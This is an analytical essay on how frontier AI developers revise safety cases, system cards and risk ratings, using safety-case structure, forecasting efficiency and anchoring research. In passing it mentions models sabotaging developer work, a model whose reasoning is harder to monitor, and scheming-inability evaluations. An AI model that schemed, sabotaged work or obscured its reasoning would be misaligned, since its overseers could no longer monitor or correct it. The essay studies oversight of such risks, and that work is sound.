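# Revising published safety cases and risk assessments without losing credibility

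## What developers publish about risk, and four ways it can change

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about how dangerous those models could be and what the companies do about it. The documents mostly cover catastrophic dangers: a model helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or working against the people who run it, which researchers call misalignment. Models improve within months and the methods for testing them change nearly as fast, so the documents change too. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main safety policy, lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. When a claim changes, readers have to work out whether the publisher learned something, had made a mistake, or found the old claim inconvenient.

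### The documents and the claims in them

Developers publish a system card, which some call a model card, when they release a model. In it, they claim only that this version of the model behaved a certain way on the tests they ran. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as the model before it. The card also reports that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. Users and outside researchers read these cards, and governments have asked for them. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, critics told Fortune (2025) that the company had broken commitments it made to the US government and at an international summit.

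A scaling policy, also called a frontier safety framework, covers a whole company. It sets out which safeguards the company will apply if its models gain certain capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with a published policy. An internal group of company leaders oversees OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. These policies have a wider audience than they did in 2023 because lawmakers have built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research center GovAI, traces California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to them.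 A company that revises its policy may therefore be changing a document that regulators considered when they wrote their rules.

The "if" in a scaling policy is a capability threshold, a defined level of ability at which the policy calls for more safeguards or scrutiny. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards while still in development. In biology, High means that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could do so, so a High classification does not always mean that the company found the model had reached the threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical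 Capability Levels and defines each as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. Google also sets "alert thresholds" below these levels to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

Anthropic began publishing risk reports in February 2026 and has committed to a new one every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic's own experts draft it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Its claim is much broader than any in a system card. The company has to consider together what its models can do, how they tend to behave and how well its safeguards work, state how much risk remains, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. The conclusion is usually a risk rating of a word or two,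 such as "very low". Google's nearest counterpart, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), assesses a single model against the company's framework.

The last type, the safety case, comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Typically the developer writes it, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator uses it to make a decision. It covers a single system, unlike a scaling policy, and must explain why the test results show that the system is safe enough, which a system card need not do. Google's framework calls for one whenever a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. Anthropic came close to writing one when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued, in *Anthropic's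 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, that the risk of its deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. According to researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, full safety cases for frontier AI do not exist yet. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, say that nobody yet knows how to write robust arguments that such systems are safe.

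### Four kinds of revision

Suppose a developer says publicly in spring that the risk of its model sabotaging the company's own work is very low, and promises to stop deployment if the rating ever goes above "low". In autumn it changes the claim, the threshold or the promise. Any such change is a revision, and revisions come in four distinct kinds.

It might have found that staff miscounted the data, entering 3 failures in 1,000 test runs where the logs show 30. The claim was wrong when it was published, and fixing it is a correction. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained a small error of this type. The company had asked 16 staff members whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. One of the 16 had never directly answered the question. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from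 automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the accurate wording would have been that one participant did not answer and that the other 15, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR still agreed with the rating of "very low", so a correction can leave the conclusion unchanged.

The spring data may instead have been fine, but a new model came out in summer and behaved worse. The old claim was reasonable when the developer made it but is now out of date, so changing it is an update. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. This looks like an update, based on the account in Axios (2026), *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

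A redefinition changes the standard used to judge a risk, such as the meaning of a term, a threshold or a testing method, without changing the finding. Suppose "very low" meant less than one chance in a thousand per year in spring, but less than one in a hundred by autumn. If the developer's estimate rose from one in 2,000 to one in 200 over the same period, the risk would have grown tenfold while the published wording stayed the same. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy log that it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 "to better track the threat model of concern". A redefinition can also be slight. Readers had pointed out that a phrase about AI doubling the rate of progress could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and in version 3.1, a month earlier, Anthropic specified capabilities. Anthropic considers this a clarification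 with no significant change of substance, which is fair, but the threshold has changed for anyone who had read the phrase the other way.

The last kind of change is a withdrawal, in which the developer keeps the rating, the evidence and the meaning of the words but drops its promise to stop if the risk is rated above "low". The best-known real case is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to give up its general commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

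Corrections and updates are the hardest to tell apart, because the difference depends on what information the developer had at publication, which outsiders seldom know. Developers can also be tempted to call a correction an update, since that suggests they learned something rather than that they were careless. A withdrawal can also look like a redefinition if the developer words the new threshold so that the original commitment never takes effect.

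### Why one document mixes them

By the time developers reopen a document, they usually have several reasons to revise it. The change log of the GPT-6 Astra card, for example, covers less than four weeks. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests and removed a chart that it thought was confusing. On September 22, it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, because it had run them with the wrong configuration. The same day, it noted that it had changed some of the alignment tests, put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, and added appendices on other products. OpenAI did at least list the correction and the test changes as separate entries. It also warns that scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch, so two cards can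 give different scores for the same model without either being wrong.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report combined more consequential changes. The company raised the misalignment rating, downgraded a February verdict on its own safety, and disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts. If the filters were already off in February, the downgrade is a correction, because the February verdict rested on safeguards that were not fully in place. Most of the press coverage led with the rating.

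Readers need to know which kind of change was made because each supports a different conclusion. A correction is a reason to ask how carefully the publisher handles data and whether other figures have the same fault, but it doesn't mean the models have become more dangerous. After an update, readers have reason to reconsider the risk from the models themselves. After a redefinition, the old and new ratings aren't comparable, so plotting them on one chart can hide a rise in risk or show one that didn't happen. Withdrawing a promise matters most to people who made plans based on it, whatever the evidence on risk.

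In the survey episode, METR published two separate reviews, one of Anthropic's report as it stood on April 27, 2026, and one that allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. An appendix covers the differences. METR (2026) advises readers to start with the original review. In the executive summary of the updated review, METR says it has no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence. Someone with only that version could miss that there had been an error unless they read the appendix.

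### What credibility means here

Credibility here means readers' justified willingness to rely on a publisher's next claim without checking it themselves. We define it by the next claim because most readers cannot check the current one. For example, Anthropic's case on automated research relied on the company's own tests, monitoring and survey, of which the public saw only summaries.

Readers' reliance on a publisher must also be justified. They may rely on it out of habit or liking, and a true conclusion is not enough to justify that. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but wrote that it would likely have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It reached its conclusion partly from its own measurements and from months of public use without credible reports of trouble. A reader who simply took Anthropic's word would have reached the right conclusion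 but had poor grounds for trusting the company again.

A publisher can become less popular but more credible by disclosing bad news it could have withheld. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the AI companies, had been skeptical of risk reports. The August report contained unflattering disclosures, and in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he called it a moderately positive update on the whole, provided that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. He is one reader, and outsiders cannot verify whether his condition holds.

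Credibility is also different from consistency. If a pressure gauge shows the same value every day, the boiler may be steady or the gauge may be stuck, and the readings alone are not enough to tell which. Five reports in a row that conclude risk is "very low" are reassuring only to the extent that the publisher would have reached a different conclusion if the evidence had been worse.

Models change so fast that a developer that never revises its published claims must be ignoring evidence. But if it revises freely, it can escape any test by changing any claim that a result threatens. Either practice can be made to sound respectable, as standing by a commitment or as keeping a "living document", which is Anthropic's phrase for its policy.

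The two are hard to tell apart from outside, as a minor episode from 2024 shows. Anthropic's policy then required a round of model evaluations every three months. The company finished one round three days late, disclosed this itself, and extended the interval to six months in the next version of the policy. Anthropic explained that the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. That explanation is plausible, and the delay did no evident harm, but a company that merely found the deadline inconvenient would make the same change.

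Anthropic has since written a rule against the second motive. In its current policy, it promises to "strive to avoid" making its safety goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. It keeps past versions of the goals online, and each risk report must cover any changes to the goals and any goals it missed. Outsiders can therefore see that a goal has changed, but they still depend largely on Anthropic's own account of why.

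## How a safety case is kept in step with its evidence

Readers would depend less on a developer's account of its own motives if they could see which evidence supports each claim. A risk rating such as "very low" doesn't show this. If one of the tests behind the rating turns out to be flawed, only the people who wrote the rating know whether it still holds. In a safety case, the developer has to write down which evidence supports each claim, so an outsider can trace which claims depend on a flawed test.

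### The parts of a safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model cannot give hackers dangerous help. This is called an inability argument, because it relies on the model lacking the ability even without safeguards. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer splits it into sub-claims, and splits those again, until each is specific enough for a test result or an expert's judgment to support it.

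The template mostly uses two kinds of step. In a decomposition, the developer divides a claim into parts that together cover it, such as conventional attacks and novel ones. In a substitution, the developer replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check. For example, the claim that a model is weak at real-world hacking becomes the claim that it scores low on hacking exercises. The first kind of step assumes that the list of parts is complete, and the second that the exercises resemble real hacking. Goemans and colleagues write these assumptions into the case but give no evidence for some, such as the assumption that they have identified all the main ways in which testing could understate a model's ability.

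A defeater is a finding that would undermine a step in a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it. Suppose the claim is that a model cannot solve a certain exercise. The claim is rebutted if the model solves it, and undercut if the testers forgot to give the model a web browser, since nobody knows how it would have done with one.

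Finally, a safety case has a scope, the conditions under which its argument holds. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools and for a set amount of further training. Once the model exceeds those allowances, the developer must prepare a new case, even if no test has failed.

### One failed test

This example uses a simplified version of the cyber template with invented results. At release, the model scored below a "cybersecurity apprentice" on two sets of exercises, one on finding software flaws and one on exploiting them. The developer concluded that the model could not raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level in attacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also ran separate tests on spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one victim) and set up monitoring for new kinds of attack.

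Six months later, engineers give the model new tools and rerun all the tests. It now beats the apprentice at finding flaws, and nothing else changes. The table compares this with a different problem, where the scores stay the same but an outside reviewer discovers that the testers made little effort to draw out the model's full ability in any of the tests.

| Claim | Higher flaw-finding score | Weak testing throughout |
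|---|---|---|
| Deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| No serious help with conventional attacks | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level against infrastructure | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Cannot beat an apprentice at finding flaws | False | Unsupported |
| Cannot beat an apprentice at exploiting flaws | Stands | Unsupported |
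| No serious help with spear phishing | Stands | Unsupported |
| No unacceptable risk from novel attacks | Stands | Stands |

The labels "false" and "unsupported" follow *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), which applies a method called Assurance 2.0. A confirmed defeater makes a claim false if it contradicts the claim exactly, and unsupported if it only casts doubt. Either way, every claim that rests on it, up to and including the top claim, becomes unsupported. The top claim may still be true. For example, a model that is good at finding flaws might still be of little use to a non-expert, but the developer has lost its published reason for saying so.

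Barrett and colleagues also tried to calculate how much confidence a developer loses when one part of a safety case weakens. They took a fragment of the cyber case with seven parts, all of which must hold. If the parts are independent, their probabilities multiply, so 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952). If confidence in one part then drops to 90%, confidence in the whole falls to about 86%. They doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% on some of the parts, such as a prediction that executives would take a model offline within a day of the top claim failing. The loss also depends on the argument's structure, because confidence in a claim falls less if it has other, separate lines of support when one fails. We think such figures are more useful for finding the doubt that matters most than for measuring safety.

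The second problem in the table does more damage than the first, although no score has changed, because all the tests share one weakness. A real safety case, published by Google DeepMind in 2025, has a similar problem. It argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue its own goals covertly. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They weighed the evidence and built arguments against the conclusion. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review found only "weak confirmation" for the stronger claims about the model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation. It also lists both claims' reliance on the same testing method as a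 serious open problem.

The table also helps show whether a revision is an update or a correction. The new tools call for an update because they arrived after publication. If better tests produce a higher score, the developer owes readers a correction, because the testing was weak from the start.

The developer could respond to the higher score by adding safeguards and arguing that they would stop an attacker. It could also raise the threshold from an apprentice to a more skilled hacker, which might restore every claim in the first column without any new evidence about the model. Readers could at least see the change, because the threshold is part of the claim's wording.

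### Linking claims to live measurements

A developer that changes its models every few weeks can hardly redo this analysis by hand each time. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, December 2024) proposes a partly automated system that borrows from the self-driving car industry. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two main components. One is the "checkable safety argument", which ties claims to the current state of the AI system in a form software can check. If the case describes last month's model and a new one is running, the software should detect the mismatch.

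The other component is the safety performance indicator, which is required by UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that an indicator combines a measured quantity with a trigger value and belongs to a particular claim. When the measurement crosses the trigger, the claim counts as violated. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, and UL 4600 does not allow a company to rely on them alone. Leading indicators, such as a fail-safe that activates unexpectedly, give warning before serious harm occurs.

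In the cyber example, software could rerun the flaw-finding exercises after every change to the model or its tools. The developer might set the trigger at 80% of the apprentice's score to leave time to react. Once the model passed that threshold, the software would flag the claim about finding flaws and every claim that depends on it. Someone would then have to decide whether to test further, restrict the model or rewrite the argument.

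Denney and Pai work through an example with made-up numbers in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), for an aircraft that taxis by itself using a camera. One safeguard, which disengages the camera system when that system goes wrong, worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. They set the trigger at more than two failures in ten taxi runs. Suppose the operator then relaxes the safeguard to clear the runway faster, and it fails in four of ten runs. Pooling the old and new trials gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%. The new runs also suggest that the runway markings are obscured more often than expected. Together these changes raise the estimated chance of running off the side of the runway from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000.

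That is a 50% increase, but the aircraft stays in the same official risk category, so someone who saw only the category would miss the change. If the operator also relaxes the emergency braking, the estimate reaches about 24 in 100,000, which is fifteen times the original figure and over the approved limit, even though there may not have been a single accident.

Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a template for a cyber safety case rather than on the case for a deployed model. The demonstration supports the idea that a developer could connect such an argument to measurements, but it does not show how many real failures the system would catch. Much of the work also remains manual. Denney and Pai's software imports data, calculates the indicators and colors them green or red. They expect it could make some changes to a case automatically and would pass others to people. They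 had not yet developed a full method for choosing indicators.

People also have to decide how to respond to a warning. Goemans and colleagues want a safety case to include a protocol for revising it when threats change, and another for taking the model offline in an emergency. But they list developers' strong incentives not to shut a model down as a defeater. Better measurement doesn't change those incentives, so it matters who has the authority to act and whether that person is also responsible for the product's revenue.

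Since then, researchers have proposed more infrastructure for keeping cases current. After reviewing 112 studies, Lee and colleagues suggest a registry of checked safety cases, where overseers could trace changes between versions. They point out that many companies build products on another company's model, which may change without notice. A product's safety case can therefore go out of date even when its owner has changed nothing.

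Some safety engineers think the problem begins earlier. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that AI researchers mostly use safety cases to justify releasing a finished model, whereas engineers in older industries develop them from the start of design until the system retires. They say an aircraft is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash. Habli isn't against revising safety cases, since he wrote an early paper on dynamic safety cases with Denney and Pai in 2015.

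Feakins and colleagues also criticize the cyber template directly, pointing out that Goemans and colleagues give evidence for their claim about novel attacks but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. That claim is the only one in our table to survive both problems, perhaps partly because there is so little argument to attack.

Their criticism applies to dynamic safety cases too. If a case starts with the release tests, revising it faster will not expose a bad decision made during training. AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it, as Lee and colleagues emphasize, so they have to rely more on tests than jet engine makers do. But they still make design decisions that they could record and justify early on, such as whether to remove material about chemical and biological weapons from the training data.

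### Reviews by the calendar

Older industries review safety on a schedule, even if no indicator has crossed its trigger. Nuclear operators usually review each plant every ten years. They compare it with current standards as well as those in force when it opened, and assess the combined effects of aging and small modifications. UK offshore oil and gas operators have had to produce safety cases since 1992, following the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. They must review each case thoroughly at least every five years, or sooner if the regulator tells them to, and the regulator must accept any material change.

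Under UL 4600, by contrast, a company monitors its indicators throughout the product's life. This is much faster than waiting for a scheduled review, but it directs attention to the claims that have indicators. A scheduled review also makes someone re-examine the claims that have none.

The nuclear industry's ten-year interval between reviews would be far too long for AI, but its practice of checking a system against today's standards is useful because it can reveal a weakness that was acceptable, or unknown, at the time of approval. AI developers could make this check at fixed dates and also whenever a model exceeds what its safety case allows for, as in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. The offshore rules add an outside body with the power to demand a review, which a developer can't supply for itself.

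### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in mid-air, and all fourteen people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who investigated for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

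The safety case was supposed to find dangers like this. Haddon-Cave found that the work had become a paperwork exercise, and that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for some thirty years. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but presented the job as complete.

Thirty years of flying suggested that such fires were rare, but provided little evidence about whether fuel could reach the duct. A lagging indicator that counted such fires would have shown no problem until the day of the accident.

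Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues say the Ministry of Defence considered this idea and rejected it. They warn that AI developers could end up with "paper safety" too, although they accept that the researchers they criticize test models rigorously.

People who build a safety case are tempted to look for support, so *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends writing a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. Barrett and colleagues (2025) compare this to a trial, where the defense and the prosecution are both biased but correct each other. They cite a missile defense system that outside reviewers found could launch by accident. Someone involved in challenging its safety case credited the discovery partly to the fact that the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm the system was safe.

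Outside review is not enough, though, as QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that a failed attempt to break a system is reassuring only if the attackers were capable and had good reason to succeed. Likewise, a review that finds no faults should reassure readers only if the reviewers were capable and had good reason to find them.

### What indicators miss

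Indicators are best at catching failures that someone has already thought of. For example, it is easy to check automatically that a filter is switched on. Such a check might have revealed much sooner that contractor traffic was unfiltered, a failure Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. But no one can write a check for a type of attack they haven't imagined. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while all its indicators look normal, and that a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator.

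They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves, for instance by recording every loss that occurs without an earlier warning from a lower-level indicator. A company with a fleet of cars could learn a lot this way, because it sees many minor incidents. The method is much less helpful for catastrophic risks from AI, where the first recorded loss might be the catastrophe.

Frequent automatic revision also makes it easier for standards to slip. Denney and Pai describe "practical drift", in which operators relax one safeguard after another for sensible reasons, and the lack of accidents hides the growing risk. If software accepted any revision that raised the estimated risk by no more than 5% over the last accepted figure, one such revision a month could raise the risk by 80% in a year without setting off an alarm. Denney and Pai instead compare each new estimate with the originally approved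 level. They also insist on keeping the same measurement when operators relax the safeguard it tracks, so that the looser practice still counts as a violation of the old requirement.

Keeping old arguments visible helps as well. In a trial safety case for an imaginary robotics company, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues struck out one step but left it in place with a pointer to its replacement. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why reviewers dismissed a doubt and which assumptions they relied on. If a developer dismissed a doubt because the model had no internet access, for example, its staff would know from the record to reconsider that doubt when they connect the model to the web.

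Records are of limited use if nobody understands them. In their 2026 paper, Barrett and colleagues say that a good safety case used to be enough to show that the people who made it understood the system. They worry that this is no longer true, because developers work under time pressure and AI can produce coherent-looking documents that nobody has thought through. They want the people who approve a system to show that they can explain the safety case's argument, challenge it, and predict what would follow if part of it changed. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.

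## Why published estimates move too little

A developer that accepts a published estimate is out of date still has to decide how far to move it. It can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, if it can put numbers on how probable the danger seemed before and how many times more likely the new evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

Suppose a developer estimates a 5% chance that its model would sabotage the company's work given the opportunity. Monitoring then finds an incident that is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by four gives 4 to 19, or 4 chances in 23, which is about 17%. The estimate has more than tripled, but the danger is still unlikely.

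A wary assessor might move the estimate only halfway and publish 11%. The table shows how the estimate changes if no further evidence arrives and the assessor keeps closing half the remaining gap.

| Report | New evidence | Assessor who moves fully | Assessor who moves halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 5% | 5% |
| Second | The incident | 17.4% | 11.2% |
| Third | None | 17.4% | 14.3% |
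| Fourth | None | 17.4% | 15.8% |

The halfway assessor raises the estimate in the third and fourth reports without any new evidence. Readers will probably assume that something else has gone wrong. Anyone who relied on the second report planned for a risk of 11% when the evidence already supported 17%.

In practice, the hard part is justifying the factor of four. Nobody has measured how often sabotage-prone models cause such incidents, and honest experts could disagree. A factor of two would justify an estimate of just under 10%, and a factor of ten would justify 34%. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a single revision was too small, but they can detect a habit of revising too little from a long series of revisions.

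### Testing a forecaster's revisions

*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) introduced the concept of an efficient forecast, which reflects all the information available when it was made. Only news should change such a forecast, and nobody can predict news from information the forecaster already had. So knowing the earlier revisions should not help an outsider guess the next one. The halfway assessor fails this test, because each revision in the table is followed by another half its size in the same direction.

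Nordhaus applied this test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Fifty of his 51 tests showed a positive correlation between successive revisions, whereas efficient forecasts would have shown none. An earlier paper, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984), found that major forecasters were rational in many ways but absorbed news slowly. The pattern was consistent with an aversion to large, rapid changes.

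Efficient revisions can go in one direction more often than the other. Say the sabotage incident has a 40% chance of occurring between two reports if the danger is real, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Beforehand, there is an 11.5% chance that the estimate will rise from 5% to 17.4%, and an 88.5% chance that it will fall to 3.4%. Weighted by those chances, the two possible estimates average 5%. If a danger starts out improbable, an honest series of estimates would usually fall slightly and occasionally rise sharply.

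Economists can also compare revisions with what eventually happened. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, fit a line of this form:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise

If b is zero, the size of a revision does not help predict the remaining error. Forecasters tend to stop short if b is positive and overshoot if it is negative. The halfway assessor moves 6.2 points and is still 6.2 points short on average, so b is 1. An assessor who moved three quarters of the way would have a b of one third. The size of a positive b therefore measures how sluggish forecasters are. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found widespread signs of sluggishness in American and international data.

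*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) used the same method and found that individual forecasters typically overreact to news, even though the consensus underreacts. This can happen because forecasters know different things. If ten forecasters each learn a different fact, each may respond strongly to their own, but the average will still move less than it would if all ten knew every fact.

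It isn't obvious which finding applies to an AI developer. A company publishes its rating as a single forecaster, but it reaches that rating by combining the views of teams that have seen different evidence, and executives then approve it. I expect a rating negotiated this way to behave more like a consensus forecast, though nobody has tested this.

A third test can be applied without knowing the outcome, which matters for catastrophes that may never happen. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) compares how much a probability moves with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average.

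An estimate that goes from 50% to 95% in one step has a movement of 0.45², or 0.2025, and its uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.0475. If it climbs there in nine steps of five points, uncertainty falls just as much, but the movement is only a ninth as large. Evidence can arrive in small pieces, but then some of them should point the other way, and a series that climbs steadily to near certainty should be rare. An estimate that swings between 5% and 17% and ends where it began has the opposite problem, because it has moved a lot without reducing uncertainty.

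### The pull of an earlier number

One reason published estimates move too little is anchoring, the influence of an earlier number on a later judgment. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, then asked them to estimate it. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65.

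In 2014, the Many Labs project reported that four anchoring effects replicated strongly across 36 samples totaling more than 6,000 people. In one test, some participants read that New York is more than 1,500 miles from San Francisco, and others that it is less than 6,000 miles away, before estimating the distance. A leading question in a staff survey could influence answers in the same way.

In the wheel-of-fortune anchoring experiment, the number on the wheel was random, so any effect it had on people's estimates about Africa was an error. Last year's risk rating, however, summarizes real evidence, and Bayes' rule also starts from the old estimate. The old rating is a harmful anchor only if it influences the new one more than the evidence behind it justifies.

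Campbell and Sharpe (2009), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, tested whether experts' consensus forecasts of monthly economic releases from 1990 to 2006 stayed too close to earlier months' figures. Forecasts with this bias should tend to fall between the earlier figures and the actual one. For example, if employment grew by 100,000 last month and the evidence now supports 200,000, anchored experts might forecast 170,000 and be 30,000 too low on average. Campbell and Sharpe found broad and significant evidence of this bias.

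Investors seem to have allowed for anchoring, since bond yields responded only to the part of the forecasters' error that could not be predicted from it. Readers of AI risk reports could likewise treat a small increase in estimated risk as a sign of a larger one. But bond traders had years of monthly figures to learn from, and readers who guess at the correction may exaggerate a revision that was the right size.

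Writing an estimate down can make people less responsive to later evidence. In *Information Processing and Commitment*, Falk and Zimmermann (2018) asked some participants to write down a first estimate before they received more information. This substantially reduced the accuracy of their final beliefs, because they neglected information that challenged their first estimate. The experimenters controlled who wrote an estimate first, which supports a causal interpretation. They attribute the effect mainly to an internal desire to be consistent, so it doesn't require an audience, although concern for reputation may add to it.

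An earlier estimate could anchor people more strongly in a company than in an experiment, because publishing a risk rating under a chief executive's name is a bigger commitment than giving a number to a researcher. The effect could also be weaker, because a company can give the next assessment to different people. A developer could ask staff who did not work on the last report to estimate the risk from the current evidence before showing them the old rating. Most of them would already know that rating, so this would not remove the anchor entirely, but it would still be useful to compare their estimate with the authors'.

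### Moving a hurricane track in small steps

Some forecasters deliberately revise their forecasts gradually. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a new forecast every six hours during a storm, based largely on computer models whose predicted tracks can swing widely from one run to the next. *Tropical Cyclone Track Prediction* (Zelinsky and Pasch, 2023), a set of training slides, tells forecasters that the previous official forecast strongly constrains the new one. A big change that they later have to reverse can damage credibility, so they normally change the forecast in small increments. The center would rather lag events a little than swing back and forth, which forecasters call "windshield wipering".

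Hurricane Dennis, in July 2005, is their example of the policy working. At first the official track crossed the far western end of the Florida Panhandle, near the average of the models. Six hours later the models shifted sharply west toward New Orleans, but the forecasters moved the track only as far as Alabama. Twelve hours after that, most of the models swung back east, leaving the official track near the middle of the models and very close to Dennis's actual path. If the forecasters had followed the models, they would have alarmed New Orleans and then changed the forecast back within a day.

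The small step may also have been the right response to the evidence. If a single model run is noisy, Bayes' rule calls for only a small move toward it. The error is to stop short of the estimate that the new result justifies, which may itself be well short of that result. WLRN (2025), covering Hurricane Erin, reported that forecasters usually wait for another model run before making a substantial change, which can be sound when the next run is six hours away.

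The forecasts for Hurricane Irene in August 2011 show how revising an estimate cautiously can both help and hurt. *Introduction to the NHC Forecast Process* (Berg and Brown 2011) goes through them one by one. From the night of August 21 to the next morning, the National Hurricane Center moved the track east in three consecutive forecasts, and in two of them it stopped short of the models' average. Three moves in the same direction are consistent with forecasts that lag behind the evidence, although new model runs also contributed. Two days later, holding steady helped, because the models jumped farther offshore and then came back toward the official track within twelve hours.

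The forecasters also published a discussion with each forecast. In both cases where they moved the track only part of the way, they wrote that it was still to the left or west of the models' average, so a careful reader could see that it might move further. An AI developer that wants to raise a rating cautiously could likewise publish the official rating alongside the estimate its staff would give based only on the current evidence.

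Caution has not made the tracks inaccurate overall. PreventionWeb's *Which hurricane models should you trust in 2025?* (2025) reports that the center's forecasts for the 2024 Atlantic season set accuracy records at every time interval and beat every individual model in almost all cases. Much of that success probably comes from combining models, so it doesn't show that smoothing helps. Gradual revision seems less suited to forecasting a storm's strength, which can change much faster than its course. Berg and Brown acknowledge that the center's strength forecasts tend to be conservative and rarely include rapid changes, which the models also have trouble predicting. The danger from an AI model could be more like a storm's strength than its track, because a new model or tool can add an ability all at once.

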